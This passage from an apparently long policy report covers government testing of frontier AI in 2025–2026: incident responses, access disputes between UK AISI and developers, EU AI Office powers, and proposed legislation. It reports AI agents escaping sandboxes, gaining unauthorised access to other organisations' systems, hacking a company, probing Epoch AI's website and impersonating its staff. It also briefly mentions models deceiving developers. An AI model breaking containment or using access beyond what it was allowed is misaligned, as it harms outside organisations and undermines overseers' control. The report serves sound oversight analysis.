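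Containment should usually take priority over an accurate score, because the people at risk never agreed to take part. Restricting internet access can make testers underestimate a model's ability, which misleads officials, but testers can report the restriction and treat the score as a minimum. The loss of accuracy may be modest. UK AISI published the Zero Energy results two months after it resumed work, so the new controls have not stopped it from finding very high ability.

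The institute described the October changes as one phase of continuing work and does not claim to have removed the risk. It had already warned that no organisation's defences stay sufficient indefinitely. It was also checking past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. In August it could not say how likely such behaviour was in other settings, but it warned that capable agents inside AI companies could cause harm, because staff there may use models with fewer restrictions than the public versions.

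### Incidents at companies and other testers

UK AISI's incident was one of several in 2026, and the agents reached systems outside their test environments in different ways. OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox and hacked another company. Anthropic's models reached outside systems because of a configuration mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live.

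Those models' behavior was more excusable than Mythos 5's in the British test, because their instructions were false. But the consequences were worse, because the models got into real systems, while the most serious attempts in the British test failed.

Anthropic also took much longer than UK AISI to find the problem. It disclosed three cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 records. That search missed some tests with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious. UK AISI noticed its own incident within three days, so monitoring during a test seems far more useful than even a very large search months later.

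The same outside partner had built all four of Anthropic's tests. Using a contractor saves a developer or an institute from building everything itself, but one contractor's mistake can affect many tests. Institutes that share software and tasks face a similar risk.

The American centre has published advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. This is a sensible job for a body that helps industry write voluntary standards, and the advice could help small testing firms that have no security team. But the centre can't require anyone to follow the advice or report an incident.

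Similar problems continued after UK AISI published its lessons. In October 2026, agents in an alignment test run by Trajectory Labs, another outside evaluator, probed the website of the research group Epoch AI for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents did not reach any private data.

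## Access by agreement or by law, 2025 to 2026

UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer supplies it. Anthropic withheld one in September 2026, when MPs were already questioning whether voluntary promises were enough.

### Agreements with developers

The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Both covered security research and the use of AI in public services. In December UK AISI announced a further research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which agreed to share models, data and ideas. They planned to study how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how AI affects users emotionally, and how it might affect work and the economy. An agreement with Microsoft, which includes safeguard testing, followed in May 2026, the same month Microsoft signed its agreement with the American centre.

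Research agreements can give testers access that a short pre-release test does not. UK AISI had to leave two OpenAI models out of part of its study of cheating because it lacked full access to their reasoning. An agreement to study reasoning jointly could prevent this problem with Google's models.

But a memorandum of understanding normally records intentions and is not legally binding. A developer that stopped sharing models might lose some influence with ministers, but the institute could not take it to court.

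Companies have a mixed record on looser promises. In 2024 a Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only 12 published policies by December 2025, although most of the leading Western developers had published one.

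### The dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI. Jones (2026) writes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

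A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners received the models, and called this the policy for "every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with earlier practice, since UK AISI received Mythos Preview in April, when Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release. American officials may have tested that model first, but if so, UK AISI still got access.

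Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the government to widen access. OpenAI's actions are less clear. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with three models launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company publicly explained how it had responded.

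UK AISI still had some contact with OpenAI's models. On 29 September, Constantin (2026) reported the institute's results on another model in the same family, in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The institute may have received that model before the White House's request, so the results don't show that OpenAI ignored it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access without displeasing the White House, according to a Reuters account (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that testing before release would continue. The Telegraph credited the change to his lobbying. Narayan said he was "very confident" about access to the latest models, but warned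 that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. Britain waited longer than that for Anthropic's strongest model, since at least 32 days passed between Jones's article of 9 September and the reversal. Downloadable models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed models' hacking ability, so a month's delay could remove between a seventh and a quarter of British defenders' warning time.

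There is good evidence that Britain has worked with OpenAI since then. On 1 December UK AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, for which it used versions with the cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers can't disable those safeguards, so OpenAI must have helped. But the published summary doesn't give the test dates, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the time the results appeared, so the summary doesn't prove that the institute had the model before the public did. It also provides no evidence about Anthropic, whose models were not tested.

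### What the findings have changed

Early access is worth defending only if someone acts on the results. The British government argues in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* that the institute's findings strengthen safeguards and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". The public record supports the first claim much better than the second:

| Case | What happened | Part played by government testing |
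|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | OpenAI repaired two flaws within one business day | CAISI found the flaws |
| Anthropic's jailbreak filters, 2025 | Anthropic redesigned its safeguards | Government testers found the weakness |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them | CAISI tested days earlier but had little influence |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | The US administration delayed the release, then approved it | CAISI had a marginal role |
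| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic released it to American organisations | UK AISI had no access before release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Britain's cyber security agency told organisations to reassess their defences | UK AISI's results prompted the warning |

The repairs are the clearest successes, although a company's own testers might have found some of the flaws eventually.

The American restrictions show that a government can stop a model from spreading, but they are poor evidence that testing has influence. Transformer attributes the decision on Fable and Mythos to a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Chris Fall, then head of CAISI, held technical meetings with Anthropic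 and administration officials but did not make the decision.

No company is publicly known to have postponed a release mainly because of a finding by UK AISI or the American centre. UK AISI broke the safeguards of every system it tested, and developers released those systems anyway, usually after repairs. Some delays may have gone unreported, because a company that waited a week to fix a serious problem would have little reason to announce it and might describe the delay as ordinary engineering.

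Tests can also be useful when they have no effect on the developer. Constantin reported that after the GPT-6.2 Astra results, the National Cyber Security Centre addressed its advice to the organisations that might be attacked. They can improve their defences whether or not OpenAI changes its model. A test soon after release serves that purpose nearly as well as one before it, whereas finding a flaw in safeguards is most valuable while the developer can still delay the launch.

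### The European Union's AI Office

The main alternative to voluntary access is the European Union's AI Act. It imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in the stricter class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models in this class must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

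These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market before August 2025 comply. The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents, including the results of the developer's own tests. The office can then evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has obeyed the law, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk. It can request access through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including the source code.

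If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million, several times UK AISI's yearly budget.

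A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office. The panel can issue a formal alert about a dangerous model, which gives the Commission grounds to evaluate it. This lets outside scientists flag risks that officials have missed, although the Commission still decides what to do.

The Commission also buys testing expertise, and in 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total. The subjects included chemical, biological and nuclear risks, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and one contract was for software to test agents. The Act also allows the Commission to appoint outside experts to run evaluations for it. Buying expertise this way avoids slow public hiring, but officials still need to know enough to notice when a contractor's test is badly designed.

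The AI Office helped run the Network's hacking tests in 2025, but those used open models and involved no legal compulsion. The office does not appear to have published a compulsory evaluation in the four months since its enforcement powers began. That is a short time for a new legal process, and most developers may prefer to hand over documents before the office compels an evaluation. Until it completes one, nobody can know how much access a developer will give under legal pressure, or how long a dispute over access would take.

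The law is also limited to models that developers place on the European market. That limit would have mattered in September, because Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the AI Office would probably have had little basis for demanding access to it. The strength of a legal power over sales depends on how much a company wants customers in the regulator's territory.

### Bills in Congress

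American lawmakers have considered strengthening CAISI without giving it the power to demand access to models. The House science committee debated and amended the AI Security and Innovation Act in late June 2026. The bill would write the centre's existing duties into law, making it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or ignore its work. It would also require a study of whether the centre needs more authority.

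A more ambitious draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their Great American AI Act would move the centre out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and would have it license independent organisations to audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice.

According to Transformer, the draft had lost most Democrats' support by July because of a provision overriding state AI laws. The draft's sponsors had not introduced it and were trying to pass parts of it separately. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

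### Proposals in Britain

British ministers moved towards legislation slowly at first and then more quickly. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer complained that the government was legislating on cyber security but had hesitated over AI safety for fear of impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Later that month, Narayan (2026) told another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

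The government proposed its inspection and testing powers on 19 October as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Later regulations would determine much of how the powers worked, including whether inspectors could see a model before release and what they could do if they found problems.

Two parliamentary committees want to go further. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the law "patchy and confused" and said that no single body coordinates regulation. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body with power over the whole AI supply chain. But the committee's main concerns are discrimination, privacy and redress for people whom AI has harmed. A regulator designed for those problems might not be able to test whether a model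 can help with a biological weapon.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) deals more directly with testing. The committee took evidence in October from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from four leading developers and UK AISI. In its report of 18 November, it identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a legal right to see models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop a release. It also wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention on AI safety.

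These gaps are connected. A right to test a model would have prevented the September interruption only if the developer had complied, and it would not have settled what the institute should do about a bad result. Without a definition of unacceptable risk, which is another of the committee's ten gaps, officials could use a power to stop releases arbitrarily.

### Four ways to organise testing

On 12 October, the day Narayan confirmed that access would continue, UK AISI set out its plan for closer cooperation in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute wants to develop good practice with companies rather than impose requirements, and this practice could later inform formal standards. The approach suits a field in which methods change every few months, and it protects the close working relationships that have produced the best results so far. In the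 2025 safeguard tests, companies gave testers prototypes, live filter scores and frequent conversations with engineers. Even a law that required companies to hand over their models could not easily make engineers explain which attack is most likely to work.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee replies that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. Good relations in ordinary cases are little help if the company can refuse to cooperate in the most important one. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If it pressed for strong powers, it might damage the relationships it depends on.

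Supporters of statutory powers argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide which risks the public must accept. A legal power can also work when officials rarely use it, because companies have less to gain by refusing access if they know an inspector can demand it. But the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* points out that experts disagree about which risks are most urgent and how to evaluate them, and that developers know far more about their models than governments do. A law that is too precise could soon require outdated tests, while a vague one would leave ministers to decide a great deal.

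Britain has a further problem because most leading developers are American or Chinese. If the US government used export controls to stop a company from sharing a model abroad, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, a British order to share that model would force the company to break one country's law, and it would almost certainly obey the American one. The proposed powers would therefore be most useful when a company is itself reluctant to share a model, and least useful if September's dispute were repeated.

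The United States adopted testing by security agencies for cyber risks in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute has argued that state evaluators can draw on national security expertise that private evaluators lack. A security agency can also repair government systems before others get the model, and companies may trust it to keep their secrets.

That arrangement works less well for risks outside the agency's experience, such as a model deceiving its developer. It also leaves allies and the public dependent on decisions they can't examine. The White House's request in September also put protecting American systems first, which disadvantaged British defenders, whose hospitals and banks run much of the same software.

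Licensed private assessors could test more models than any government team. OpenAI and Anthropic launched three models on a single day in September, and a thorough evaluation can take several weeks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri estimate that the British assurance industry already provides 12,500 jobs. They want UK AISI to help define what assessors of critical systems must be able to do, and Britain's national accreditation service to certify the firms that qualify. The institute could then concentrate on problems private firms can't handle.

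The Federation of American Scientists based its proposal for outside assessors on the US federal programme for approving cloud services. The proposed assessors would take no money from AI developers, a condition that private firms would find harder to meet. If a developer chooses and pays its own assessor, a strict firm may lose business to a lenient one. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning assessors and charging developers a standard fee.

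Certification also needs a standard, and when UK AISI began testing, it did not think the science could yet supply one. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI thought independent tests could still encourage companies to do their best. Licensing could give weak tests more authority than they deserve, so it might be safer to begin by licensing firms to check narrower claims, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described and reported all the results.

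### The evidence behind the disagreement

People who favour agreements and people who favour laws read the September dispute differently. Diplomacy restored access in 17 days, probably faster than a court case would have. But the institute regained access because the White House reversed its position, which neither Britain nor the companies could count on. A more informative case would be one in which a developer had a commercial reason to refuse access and was under no government pressure to do so. The refusals of 2024 are the nearest example, but the companies never fully explained them.

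There is even less evidence on whether legal compulsion reduces the quality of access. UK AISI's experience shows what willing companies provide, but the AI Office has not yet published a comparable case involving an unwilling company. The main argument for relying on goodwill will be much weaker if the office's first compulsory evaluations secure models that do not refuse requests, full computing limits and help from engineers, but supporters of partnership will have a strong example if the office receives only the public version and documents.

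The case for binding decisions also depends on how accurate the tests are. Suppose a law blocked any model that scored above 50% on 40 hacking tasks. A model with a true success rate of 45% would exceed that limit by chance about one time in five. That error rate is tolerable if a high score leads to more testing, but not if it automatically stops a release. Supporters of statutory powers can accept this uncertainty and still demand access, because a law can grant the right to examine a model without setting a pass mark.

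All four approaches may also start too late. UK AISI warned in its October paper that risks now emerge during development, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants controls on how companies use models internally. A check just before public release would have come too late to prevent the July incident at OpenAI, in which agents hacked another company during a test. To test models earlier, a government would need to know that they exist, and at present it often finds out only if the developer chooses to mention them.
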